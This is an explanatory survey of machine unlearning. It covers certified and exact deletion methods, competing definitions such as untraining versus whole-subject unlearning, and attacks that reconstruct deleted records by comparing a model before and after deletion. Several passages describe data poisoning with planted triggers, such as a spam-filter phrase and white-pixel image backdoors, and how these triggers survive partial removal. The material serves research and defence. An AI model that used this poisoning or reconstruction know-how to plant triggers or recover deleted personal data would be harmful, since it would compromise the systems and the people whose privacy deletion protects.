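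Starting from a pre-trained model is attractive for the same reason that it restored SISA's accuracy, because most of what the system learns comes from the first stage of training. The last stage can then be small, fast and tolerant of noise, but the certificate applies only to that stage, which contributes the least to what the system learns.

### Certificates for deep networks

Extending the Newton step to a whole network involves many more weights. For smooth and strongly convex losses, Regehr and colleagues bound the step's error by the bound for retraining plus an extra term. Ignoring constants, this term is small if d × m² is well below ε × n², where d is the number of parameters, m the number of deletions and n the number of examples. At ε = 1, this allows thousands of deletions for a model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples. With a billion parameters and the same number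 of examples, m² has to be well below 1,000, which allows only a handful of deletions.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied the case where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. They point out that constants of the kind left out above, such as the limit on how steep the loss can get, may then be very large or even unbounded. They found that one Newton step is not accurate enough, even for a single deletion, but two steps are enough if the number of deletions stays bounded as the dataset grows. Their models are still linear models with a penalty, while a neural network's loss usually has many low points instead of one. The Hessian of a network with 4.36 million weights, small by current standards, also has about 19 trillion entries.

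Most certified methods for deep networks use noisy fine-tuning instead, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) proposed one version in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. It first scales the trained weights down to a fixed maximum length if they exceed it. Each step then computes a gradient on the retained data, scales that down too if necessary, uses it to update the weights, shrinks them slightly towards zero and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. After a set number of steps the noise stops, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data repairs some of the damage. This fine-tuning cannot weaken the certificate because it does not use the forget set.

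This procedure can be run on two models, one trained with the forget set and one trained without it. The initial scaling limits how far apart they can be. The limit on the gradients keeps them from moving much further apart, the shrinking pulls them together, and the noise hides the remaining difference. Sekhari and colleagues introduced this comparison, in which the retrained model also goes through the unlearning procedure.

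Earlier certificates of this kind, including one by Chourasia and Shah, assumed a known limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The developer needed that limit to decide how much noise to add. Koloskova and colleagues point out that this requirement effectively excluded modern neural networks, because the limit is hard to compute for them. Their method does not require the limit to be known.

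But the noise badly damages the model. If each of d weights receives noise of typical size σ, the model moves a distance of about σ√d. With 4.36 million weights, that is about 2,090σ, while the useful part of each step has a fixed maximum length. Dolgova and Stich tried the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network, with CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (random guessing would give 10%) and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

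Better tuning is unlikely to solve this. The first step forces any model into the same limited range, so the certificate holds for every training procedure. Gunn proved in 2026 that a method with this property gains nothing from the original training. At a small epsilon, a few noisy steps from a trained network therefore cannot reliably give a better model than the same steps from an untrained one.

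Dolgova and Stich made two changes. First, they split the weights into blocks and added noise to one block at a time, leaving the others fixed. The noise on each weight is as large as before, but each step disturbs only a fraction of the model, and training can adjust before the next block receives noise. Second, they replaced the limit on all possible starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. This ties the certificate to a particular training procedure, so Gunn's result no longer applies.

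In one experiment they deleted every training image in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The unlearned model scored 83.37% on test images, compared with 86.14% for a retrained model, and unlearning took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46.37 for retraining. Neither model correctly labelled any of the deleted images, as expected when the forget set contains the whole class. In other experiments they deleted a random 10% of the data, with δ = 0.00001 and several values of ε. At the strictest settings on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, ordinary noisy fine-tuning never recovered the model's accuracy, while the block-wise version kept some of it.

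The certificate now depends on how accurate the estimated distance is. Dolgova and Stich trained ten pairs of models, one on the original data and one on altered data, with the same random choices in both, and took a cautious value from the distances they measured. Ten pairs are too few to establish a limit that nearly always holds. Even with the largest of the ten distances as the limit, an eleventh pair drawn in the same way has about a 9% chance of exceeding it, far above a δ of 0.00001. Dolgova and Stich present the guarantee as conditional on the estimate, and they show how to recalculate ε for a finished run if the estimate turns out to be too low. But someone who reads only the ε and δ would not know that they depend on an estimate from ten pairs of models.

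Dolgova and Stich also prove that the original method needs a minimum amount of noise at every step. They note that this holds only for the existing style of proof, so a better analysis might permit less. So far, their experiments use networks with a few million weights, and *SoK* still treats neural networks' irregular loss surfaces as a barrier to applying certified unlearning to large models in practical use.

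During training, Gunn's own method records in compressed form how the final model would change if each example counted for less. It can later use this record to predict a chosen measurement of the retrained model, such as its loss on a given sentence, without producing that model. The proof assumes that the measurement does not change too sharply when the training data changes. Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names, by predicting how well it would handle "max" after all 18 names with an "x" were deleted. The test used 500 records, each at least as large as the model. A developer might use such predictions to find out what information a retrained model would still contain, but Gunn warns that they are not a complete unlearning method and that careless use can harm privacy.

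### Language models in parts

Exact methods have reached much larger models than noisy ones, because splitting up the training requires no noise and no assumption about the shape of the loss. But SISA's voting takes a lot of compute for a language model. According to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), splitting the fine-tuning data among n models reduces the compute for a deletion to about 1/n of that needed to fine-tune one model on everything, or half of that on average if the developer can resume from the point where the deleted example entered training. It also multiplies the compute for answering every question by n. With 20 shards, the developer runs 20 models for each answer, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

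*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes S3T, a method that reduces the work of retraining. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves a pre-trained model's weights fixed and trains a small number of added weights. S3T trains these added weights one slice of data at a time and keeps the influence of different slices in different weights, so the developer knows which weights a deletion affects. The experiments included Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the network that Dolgova and Stich used for MNIST. Training by slices performed similarly to ordinary fine-tuning. The retrained model in the guarantee again starts from the pre-trained model, whose weights S3T never changes.

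*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the idea of separate parts to larger bodies of data. A FlexOlmo model has several networks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones to use for a given piece of text. Each data owner trains an expert on a private dataset without sharing the data. The developer then combines these experts with a general one trained on public data, without any further joint training. The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. On 31 tasks, adding the private experts improved on the public expert by an average of 41%.

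When a data owner wants to withdraw, the developer can remove the expert trained on that owner's data, with no further training. If no other part of the system, including the router, depends on that data, the result is exactly the model the developer would have had if the owner had never taken part. Deleting a single document still requires retraining or removing the whole expert trained on it.

As with SISA, the comparison is with a model built from the same remaining parts. Suppose a newspaper contributes an expert trained on its archive and later withdraws that expert. The public expert stays, and its training data may include copies of the newspaper's articles or other sites' accounts of the same stories.

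## The case for removing the influence of named data and nothing more

A newspaper that withdraws the expert trained on its archive from a FlexOlmo model may find that the model still answers questions about stories the paper broke. On one view of unlearning, this is not a failure, because the archive no longer affects the model. Other sites did not withdraw their accounts of the same stories, so the model is allowed to keep using what it learned from them.

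In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers working on language models should reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the comparison. Ginart et al. and Guo et al. set the same standard for smaller models. Researchers now also use the term for training a model to refuse questions, overwriting facts in it or filtering its answers, and Yoon et al. want other names for these methods. Their paper is about terminology, but most of its reasons also support preferring the retrained model as a standard.

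### A list of documents or a subject

When a developer is asked to make a model forget a subject, somebody has to decide where the subject ends. If the model should forget how to make bombs, should it lose only the step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them? If it should forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital? Yoon and colleagues also ask what it would mean to forget Stephen King, since that might include his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the adaptations. Developers will answer these questions differently, and the training data can't show which answer is right.

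A request to delete a list of documents avoids these questions. The developer removes the documents, and the unlearned model should match a model retrained without them. If the list contains King's novels, nobody has to decide whether a plot summary is part of "Stephen King", because the unlearned model should be able to give one whenever the retrained model can.

This standard also limits how one person's request can affect other people's contributions. The critics who reviewed the novels have not asked for deletion, and the developer may have paid for their reviews. If deleting a novel also meant removing what the model learned from the reviews, the novelist would in effect be deleting the critics' work.

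Someone still has to choose a measure of how close the unlearned and retrained models are, and a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues accept that several measures are reasonable. The result also depends on the training procedure, as it does with SISA. But the developer can settle these matters before any request arrives, without deciding what the model should know about any particular subject.

The argument is weaker where it describes the retained data as authorised. A document is retained because no request named it, so the retained data can include a pirated copy of a novel. If someone found the copy, the novelist could add it to her list of documents to remove. Removing everything related to the book, including reviews, would be a different standard.

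### When a score is too low

Many tests of unlearning in language models count every failure to answer a question about the forget set as progress. Developers try to lower common measures such as ROUGE, the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. But a score can be too low if the goal is to match a retrained model. If a retrained model correctly answers 40% of the questions in a quiz on the deleted novel, an unlearned model that refuses every question is far from the target.

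A refusal can also be strong evidence of a deletion request. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that the guarantee is meant to stop any outcome from making an observer much more confident that the developer did something other than retrain. Suppose that one novelist in 1,000 has asked for deletion, that the model would ordinarily refuse to discuss one novel in 1,000, and that the developer makes it refuse whenever the novelist has asked. A refusal then raises the chance that the novelist asked for deletion from 0.1% to about 50%. If the developer instead satisfied a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, and a retrained model would refuse as rarely as the original, a refusal could raise the chance only to about 0.3%. Commercial models refuse questions for many other reasons, so a refusal may reveal less in practice.

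### Skills learned from deleted data

In these examples, the retraining standard requires less than a refusal would deliver. It can also require more.

Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions, called reasoning traces, taken without permission from another company's model. Several companies forbid the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so the developer may later have to unlearn the traces. If it trains the model to refuse the problems in them, the model will fully pass a test that uses only those problems, even though the traces may also have made it better at mathematics in general.

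Suppose the model solves 60% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without the traces solves 45%. The unlearned model's score then has to fall to about 45%. If the retrained model solves 57%, because textbooks in the retained data teach nearly the same skill, the unlearned model may keep nearly all of its ability. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a "derived capability" and hold that unlearning must remove it to the extent that the retrained model lacks it.

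By the retraining standard, a method fails if it preserves a skill that came from the forget set, even a useful one. Many developers will not welcome this, because they usually want to remove specific content and keep the model's performance on everything else, and benchmarks often reward them for doing so.

Comparison with a retrained model gives odd results when two sources teach the same thing. Suppose a developer used traces from two companies, and either set alone would have taught the model a skill. If each company asked separately for deletion, each would get a correct deletion but see almost no change in the model, because its traces had almost no influence given the rest of the training data. Only a request covering both sets would remove the skill.

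A developer doesn't want to keep anything a model learned from poisoned data. An attacker might add emails to a spam filter's training data so that the filter accepts any message containing a certain phrase. A filter retrained without those emails would treat the phrase like any other. The unlearned filter should do the same, whether or not it can reproduce the emails, and should classify messages containing the phrase more accurately than before. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even though the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Even retraining works only if the developer has found enough of the poisoned examples, because any it missed remain in the retained data.

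Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing unlearned models on new problems that require the skill, or on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and comparing the results with a retrained model's. They also recommend training the unlearned model a little further. If the deleted material reappears more easily than in a retrained model, some of its influence had remained.

### Objections to the retrained model as a target

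One objection is that the retrained model is not what the people concerned want. A model that has lost its evidence on a subject may invent a plausible answer, and someone who asked for deletion may like that even less than an accurate one. If the retained data contains the same facts, the model may still give the answer the person wanted removed.

Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that neither is about the influence of the forget set. Their definition of unlearning does not guarantee that the model will answer accurately or decline to answer. They argue that a developer who wants the model to decline to answer a question even when the retained data contains the answer is setting a policy on outputs, and should describe and test it as one. They do not say whether removing influence or controlling outputs is the better goal.

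This works as a defence of a definition, but it does not establish that a person who asks for deletion is owed nothing more. That would require the further premise that she has a claim only to her own contribution, not to what other people have written about the same things. The premise is plausible when a novelist has her novel deleted and the reviews of it remain. It is much less plausible when someone's home address is in the retained data because strangers posted it. She can ask for those posts to be deleted too, but only if she can find them.

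Another objection is that retraining a large model costs too much, even as a test. In that case, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute as long as the developer states what it is. It could be a smaller model retrained without the forget set, or the last checkpoint from before training on the forget set began. Both are imperfect; the checkpoint, for instance, also lacks everything the model later learned from the retained data.

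### Comparing the models from before and after

The case for retraining also assumes that retraining protects the person whose data the developer deletes. This is reasonable for an observer who sees only the new model. But the old model was often public too, and some people will have kept a copy of it or a record of its answers.

The guarantee does not limit what someone can learn from the old and new models together. For example, the mean of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 is 10, and deleting the 11 changes it to 9.75. Someone who knows both means, and that the number of contributors fell from five to four, can calculate the deleted number as 5 × 10 − 4 × 9.75 = 11, even though the deletion was exact. Neither mean alone would have revealed it.

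In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could tell that a developer had deleted a particular record from an ordinary classifier's training data. They retrained the classifier from scratch after each deletion. The attacker runs the record through the original and retrained models and compares their confidence in each label. To learn how deletion changes these confidence levels, she trains similar models on other data, retrains them with some records deleted, and trains another classifier to recognise the changes.

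An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data, so guessing scores 50%. For a decision tree trained on an income dataset, an attack on the original model alone scored 49.7%, and the attack on both models scored 88.2%. The effect varied a lot with the type of model. For a small neural network on the same data, the scores were 50.3% and 50.6%. The attack was also weaker against SISA and when several records were deleted at once. For one logistic regression model, deleting ten of 5,000 records together lowered the score from 97.2% to 84.2%.

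Chen and colleagues found that their attack did little better than guessing when only the predicted label was published, without the confidences. That defence is now weaker, because Lu and colleagues later designed an attack that needs only the labels, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024). Differential privacy was also effective, but it reduced the model's accuracy.

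People who never asked for deletion can lose some privacy as well. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, having both models made it slightly easier to tell who was still in the training data, with scores below 60%. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) treats this as a serious risk because people who request deletions typically have access to both models and can use them to infer who else is in the data.

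An observer can sometimes recover the deleted record itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, in effect run the Newton step backwards. Guo and colleagues' method starts from the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, Δ, and calculates the change in the weights, H⁻¹Δ. An observer with the weights from before and after already knows the change, and can multiply it by H to get Δ back:

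Δ ≈ H(w⁻ − w\*).

For the mean, H is 4 and the change is −0.25, so Δ is −1. Since Δ was 10 minus the deleted number, that number was 11. In linear regression, Δ is a multiple of the deleted record's list of features. These models usually include a feature that always equals 1, so the observer can divide Δ by its entry for that feature to recover the whole list.

H depends on the private training data, but the observer can estimate it from public data of the same kind. Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from fully retrained linear models that predict income from US census survey data, by comparing them with the original models. A leading attack that used only one such model could barely detect whether a record had been in the training data. They also recovered recognisable versions of deleted images from simple image classifiers. Their attacks require the weights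 of both models and assume that the developer deleted exactly one record. The attacks are less precise when the loss is not a squared distance, because the Newton step is then only an approximation.

The noise in Guo and colleagues' certificate would not prevent such an attack. The Newton step adds no fresh noise, so the old and new weights differ by exactly H⁻¹Δ. Someone who kept the old weights and can estimate H well can therefore recover most of the deleted record, even when the certificate is valid and its epsilon is very small.

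Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, did something similar with language models. They fine-tuned two small models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on several collections of documents. They then started again from the pre-trained models and fine-tuned them without a forget set, which was usually 10% of the data. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and tries to reconstruct the rest word by word.

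At each word, the attack favours candidates that the old model rated higher than the new one does. In the setting used for Phi-1.5, it scores a candidate by squaring the old model's probability and dividing the result by the new model's probability. Suppose a deleted medical record continues with "asthma". The old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 30% and "asthma" 20%, while the new model gives them 30% and 5%. An attacker with only the old model would pick "diabetes". With both models, she gets scores of 0.3 for "diabetes" and 0.8 for "asthma", so she picks "asthma", which became less likely when the developer removed the record.

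The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker reconstructed exactly. The medical records were synthetic.

| Data | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

An attacker with only the new model recovered almost nothing, so retraining did protect the deleted passages from anyone who gained access afterwards. For Llama 2, most of what an attacker with both models recovered came from the old one, which the developer cannot take back. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing unrelated documents into the retraining data helped only slightly. Adding noise during retraining could reduce the attack's success to about that of using the old model alone, but the new model then performed barely better on the retained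 documents than it had before fine-tuning.

Chourasia and Shah leave before-and-after comparisons out of their analysis because, they argue, the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that rely on information published before the request. A defender of retraining could make the same argument, since it would be unfair to blame an unlearning method for a copy that someone downloaded a year earlier. But with the decision tree, the attacker could learn nothing useful about the record from the old model alone. She could identify it only after the developer published the retrained model, so the deletion itself caused the leak.

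Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy. If the original training was ε-differentially private and the developer retrains with fresh random choices, the deleted record affects only the old model. If the deletion request was also fixed in advance, the two models together reveal no more about the record than ε allows for one model.

### Requests that respond to published models

People often decide whether to ask for deletion after seeing what a model does. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) imagine Alice, who tries a new language model and finds nothing to object to. The developer updates the model several times in response to other people's deletion requests. After a few weeks, it starts to output her personal information, and she asks for deletion. They also imagine Bob, who checks a model before its final release and sees no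 reason to ask for deletion. The developer then processes everyone else's requests together and publishes the weights of the final model, which outputs Bob's information. Exact unlearning would not have helped him, because his data was never in the forget set.

Alice's request depends on the models the developer published, which depend on random choices during training. Ginart and colleagues' definition rules out such requests, and the proof that SISA is exact assumes they do not occur.

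Gupta and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which that assumption fails. The training data contains every example twice, and the developer divides it at random among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for the examples in its shard and no label for anything else. The ensemble labels an example correctly if two of the three models do, which happens when the two copies land in different shards, about two-thirds of the time.

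Now suppose the owners of all the examples the ensemble gets right ask for deletion. Every remaining example has both copies in the same shard, so only one model was trained on it, and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide the remaining examples among the shards again, and the new ensemble would get about two-thirds of them right. A method with ε = 0 for fixed requests therefore has no useful ε for requests chosen this way.

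Gupta and colleagues also ran a more realistic attack on three image datasets, in which the shard models were public. They guessed which shard each photograph was in by checking which model was most confident about it, then deleted the photographs they had assigned to half of the shards. If SISA still matched retraining, the models from the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others in half of the runs. The results differed from that by more than chance could explain. Unlearning methods avoid this weakness if they use no randomness or make all their random choices after the deletion request arrives.

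*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* addresses this by hiding the random choices. The developer publishes only the ensemble's predictions, with enough noise that they reveal little about which examples went into which shard. Requests then cannot depend much on the assignment, so the guarantee for fixed requests still holds, with larger parameters. Differential privacy here protects the developer's random choices rather than the training data. Each published prediction uses up some of the protection, and when it runs out the developer retrains everything with a new assignment.

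Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorem does not give useful parameters in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires stopped their own attack with a modest loss of accuracy, though a better attack might still succeed. Five years later, Cianfarani and Cohen report that definitions for fixed requests remain popular.

Chourasia and Shah found a problem that even full retraining does not solve. In their example, the model is the sum of three training numbers, which are −2, 2 and either −1 or 1. People follow a known rule when they see the published sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does.

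If the third number is −1, the sum is −1, both negative numbers are removed, and the retrained model is 2. If the third number is 1, the sum is 1, both positive numbers are removed, and the retrained model is −2. An observer who knows the rule but never saw the original sum can work out the third number from the retrained model, even though that number is no longer in the data. Retraining took the number out of the sum, but the retrained model still depends on it because it determined which other number was removed.

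Something similar could happen with real groups of people. If a published model exposes one member of a minority group, other members may ask for deletion. Someone who sees that the group is weakly represented in the next model may then infer that the exposed person belonged to it, even after that person's data has been deleted.

Chourasia and Shah also proved that some certified methods can leak a deleted record gradually. A method may keep intermediate results to speed up later deletions, and those results may still contain information about the record. The certificate covers one release at a time, so a long series of published models can reveal the whole record even if each model stays within its epsilon.

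Their remedy no longer uses the retrained model as the comparison. The developer keeps no hidden results and has to show that the unlearned model is close to some output that depends neither on the deleted record nor on any request the record influenced. They prove that when requests respond to published models, the developer must also protect the privacy of the people still in the data to achieve this. Otherwise, a deleted record can affect the retained data through other people's reactions, as the third number did.

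They also calculate how the two kinds of protection combine. If the deletion method achieves a limit of ε₁ for requests fixed in advance, and training is differentially private with a limit of ε₂, then the limit for requests that respond to k published models is ε₁ + kε₂. (These epsilons are for a variant called Rényi differential privacy, so they are not directly comparable with those in earlier examples.) With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 1, the limit is 1.1 for one published model and 10.1 for ten. Most of each total comes from ε₂, which describes how well the developer protects everyone in the training data and is not measured by comparison with a retrained model.

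## The case for comparing with a model trained without the whole subject

Suppose the developer of the poisoned spam filter has found only 300 of the attacker's 500 emails. Retraining without those 300 is a perfect deletion by the usual definition, but the filter may well keep accepting every message that contains the attacker's phrase, which is what the developer wanted to stop.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" to mean two different things. They call the first "untraining", which means reversing the effect of training on the named examples. They would keep "unlearning" for removing the behaviour or concept that those examples represent. The terms are modelled on training, which fits a model to a finite list of examples, and learning, which in the statistical sense means doing better on new examples of the same kind. Someone who asks a company to delete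 her photographs needs untraining, and the owner of the spam filter needs unlearning.

### The second definition

Let F⁺ be the set of all examples in D that show the behaviour, whether or not anyone has named them. The forget set F is a representative part of F⁺. A procedure U unlearns the behaviour if the distribution of

U(A(D), F, D) matches that of A(D \ F⁺).

Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure the match. U receives the same inputs as before, but the comparison model now comes from whole-subject deletion, which removes every training example that bears on the subject. If the request names all of those examples, F and F⁺ are the same set and the two definitions are equivalent.

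Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes that includes many circles and a few stars. The original model predicts every shape correctly. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the others, but it gets the deleted star wrong, because too few stars remain. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and every other shape right. The example assumes, as they acknowledge, that a model trained without circles or stars would fail on all of them.

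The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack tests whether particular examples were in a model's training data. If it detects no trace of F, that is some evidence of untraining but none of unlearning, since the model may have learned the same behaviour from examples outside F.

### Three outcomes of deleting the named examples

What untraining does to a model's predictions depends on two quantities. Self-influence is how much likelier a model is to predict an example correctly when it trained on that example (the memorisation score). Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example. For the influence of example i on example j, it is

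Pr[A(D) predicts j correctly] − Pr[A(D \ {i}) predicts j correctly].

Triantafillou and colleagues list three outcomes:

1. If F has little influence on itself or on other examples, the model does not change. The two circles are like this.
2. If F has a strong influence on itself but little on other examples, the model fails on F and predicts everything else as before. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" is a typical case, because a model will call that cat a chair only if it trained on that photograph.
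3. If F has a strong influence on both, the model fails on F and also gets worse on other examples.

They do not list a fourth combination, in which deleting an example can change the model's output on other inputs but not on the example itself. Suppose a spam email contains "prize", which is common in the other spam, and "lottery", which appears nowhere else. A filter retrained without this email would still catch it because of "prize", but might let through new emails whose only spam word is "lottery".

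Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the distinction is needed even though the field already uses the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". A developer can pursue either goal by giving an algorithm a list of examples, and the outcome may be anything from no change to the loss of a whole concept. The existing terms leave it unclear whether they describe the list or the outcome. Triantafillou and colleagues also think it isn't enough for each paper to state its own problem clearly, because shared definitions would help researchers choose suitable baselines and apply results from one paper to another.

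One of their examples supports this. Li and colleagues (2025) found that some popular methods stop a language model from producing the exact answer they target, but the model then gives paraphrases that contain the same information. This is a failure of unlearning, but it may be correct for untraining if a retrained model would give those paraphrases too.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for untraining. The choice of word matters less than whether F⁺ gives the second task as definite a target as the first task has.

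### Deleting only part of the corrupted data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the bad data in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They corrupted image datasets in two ways. In the first, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of some training images and gave all those images the same label, so the model would learn to give that label to any image with the white pixels. In the second, they swapped the labels on half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method a random share of the corrupted images, from 10% to 100%, and measured how often the resulting model correctly labeled new images of the affected kind.

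With the white pixels, retraining did not help until the developer had found at least 80% of the corrupted images. In CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were corrupted. When the developer had found 70% of these, the remaining 150 were enough to leave the retrained model as vulnerable as the original. With the swapped labels, retraining improved the model steadily as the developer found a larger share of them.

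Retraining without F is perfect untraining by definition, so it failed because the developer was aiming at the wrong model, not because the approximation was poor. Methods that fine-tune on the retained data have the same problem, because that data still contains the corrupted images nobody found.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for F than for the rest of the data, needed far fewer examples. It removed the effect of the white pixels when only 10% of the corrupted images had been identified. But it did not help with the swapped labels, and it lowered accuracy on other images, by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the white-pixel experiment. Goel and colleagues suggest that a few weights link the white pixels to the wrong label, whereas the confusion between two classes is spread over many weights. Their measurements of the weights fit this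 explanation.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) generalizes from these results that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. That figure fits the white-pixel results better than the swapped-label results, and a more recent method has done better on both.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain why the type of corruption matters so much. They rank corruptions by regularity, or how much the corrupted examples have in common. A retrained model may learn a single random wrong label that a developer overlooked, with no further damage, but if she overlooks a few images marked with white pixels, the model can learn the rule from them and apply it to every image with the same mark.

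The paper's own method, REM, first adds spare neurons to the network. It then pushes the original part of the network away from the wrong labels in F, which also damages its general accuracy. To restore that accuracy, REM trains on all the data again, but sends every example in F through the same spare neurons. These neurons pick up the corruption, including some of what the network would otherwise learn from the undiscovered examples. Finally, REM discards the spare neurons. The table shows averages for a small network on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, over three types of corruption and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

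| Method | Corrupted images given the correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without F | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

A model trained without any of the corrupted images would probably label about 90% of them correctly, judging by its accuracy on clean images. Triantafillou and colleagues propose this model as the comparison. REM therefore comes much closer to the comparison model than retraining does, but does not match it.

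Corrupted data is an unusually easy case for the proposal. The experimenters planted the examples themselves, so they knew exactly what F⁺ contained. Every image also had a correct label, so nobody had to decide what the model should do once the corruption was gone.

### Moving the data away from a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, also want to remove more than a list of examples, but they do not compare the result with any retrained model. They start from two distributions of data: p₁, the domain to forget, and p₂, the domain to preserve. The developer edits the training data so that its distribution, p, satisfies

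KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ τ.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(q ‖ p) is the extra loss, on average, of predicting with p when the data really comes from q, and it is zero when the two are identical. The edited data must therefore be a poor guide to the unwanted domain and a good guide to the other. (Allouah and colleagues write ε for τ, but it is unrelated to the epsilon of a certificate.)

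Their main result describes the trade-off between the two conditions when both domains are bell curves of equal width. Let K be KL(p₁ ‖ p₂). The developer can reach α = K without any harm to the preserved domain, by making p the same as p₂. To reach a larger α, she has to accept a τ of at least

(√α − √K)².

For example, if the curves have width 1 and centres at 0 and 2, K is 2. To reach α = 4.5, she has to move the centre of the edited data to 3. This puts it further from the unwanted domain than the preserved data is, and raises τ to 0.5.

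Deleting the whole subject corresponds roughly to the point where p equals p₂, because only data from the preserved domain remains. Past that point, a model fits the unwanted domain worse than a model that never trained on it. Triantafillou and colleagues would count this as a departure from the target. Allouah and colleagues treat α as a minimum, so they allow a model to go further as long as it still fits the preserved domain well enough.

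The two proposals also make opposite assumptions about whether the developer can identify all the unwanted data. Triantafillou and colleagues assume that she has part of F⁺ and wants the effect of removing all of it. Allouah and colleagues assume that she can already tell which examples come from the unwanted domain, and ask how few she can delete. They propose starting with the examples least like the preserved domain. On CIFAR-10, deleting half of the cat images in this way halved a network's accuracy on cats, while random deletion had to remove 80% of them to have the same effect. The published version of the paper, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, attributes the smaller number of deletions to a domain's influence often being concentrated in a small part of its data.

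A network whose accuracy on cats has halved is still far from one trained without cats, which would never give the label. Selecting which examples to remove does not always help much. In a collection of online comments, the domain to forget was comments with certain swear words. The classifier's recall on these comments, the share of toxic ones it caught, stayed near 88% until Allouah and colleagues had removed about 80% of them, whichever way they chose them. As with the white pixels, the classifier could learn the pattern from the small share that remained.

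Their guarantee about models is weak when the edited data differs from the unwanted domain mainly in its inputs. They prove that a predictor trained on the edited data has an excess loss on the unwanted domain of at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If comments with swear words use a different vocabulary, but the same kinds of remark count as toxic in both domains, then all of the divergence is in the inputs and the guaranteed loss falls to zero or below. The edited data can then be very far from the unwanted domain while a model trained on it still classifies that domain perfectly.

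*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) replaces the divergences with a definition based on hypothesis tests. The earlier definition is a special case of the new one. The paper also extends the results for normal distributions to many dimensions and to other distributions.

### Deciding what belongs to the subject

Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and accept that in practice a developer may be unable to list every example in F⁺. This is a bigger problem than the cost of retraining. For an ordinary deletion request, the developer knows which data to leave out, even if she cannot afford to retrain. Without a full list of F⁺, she cannot train the comparison model at all, so she cannot check how close the unlearned model comes to it.

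Researchers working with large language models often do not have the training data, and their forget set may not be part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest broadening the definition to allow this. One existing method for such cases, from *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025), briefly trains the model on a small set of substitute examples with the same type of corruption, which makes the corruption stronger. It then measures how the weights changed and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weights. This may well repair a model, but someone without the original data cannot compare the result with A(D \ F⁺).

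A partial list also fails to identify the behaviour, as Triantafillou and colleagues note. Suppose the forget set is three photographs of tabby cats. The comparison model trained on every other kind of cat if the subject is tabbies, but on no cats if the subject is cats. U receives the same inputs, A(D), F and D, in both cases, so its single output distribution cannot match both comparison models. No procedure can meet the definition for both subjects unless its inputs also specify which one is meant. The developer can add that description, but she then has to decide where the subject ends, which is the kind of decision that Yoon and colleagues wanted to keep out of the definition of unlearning.

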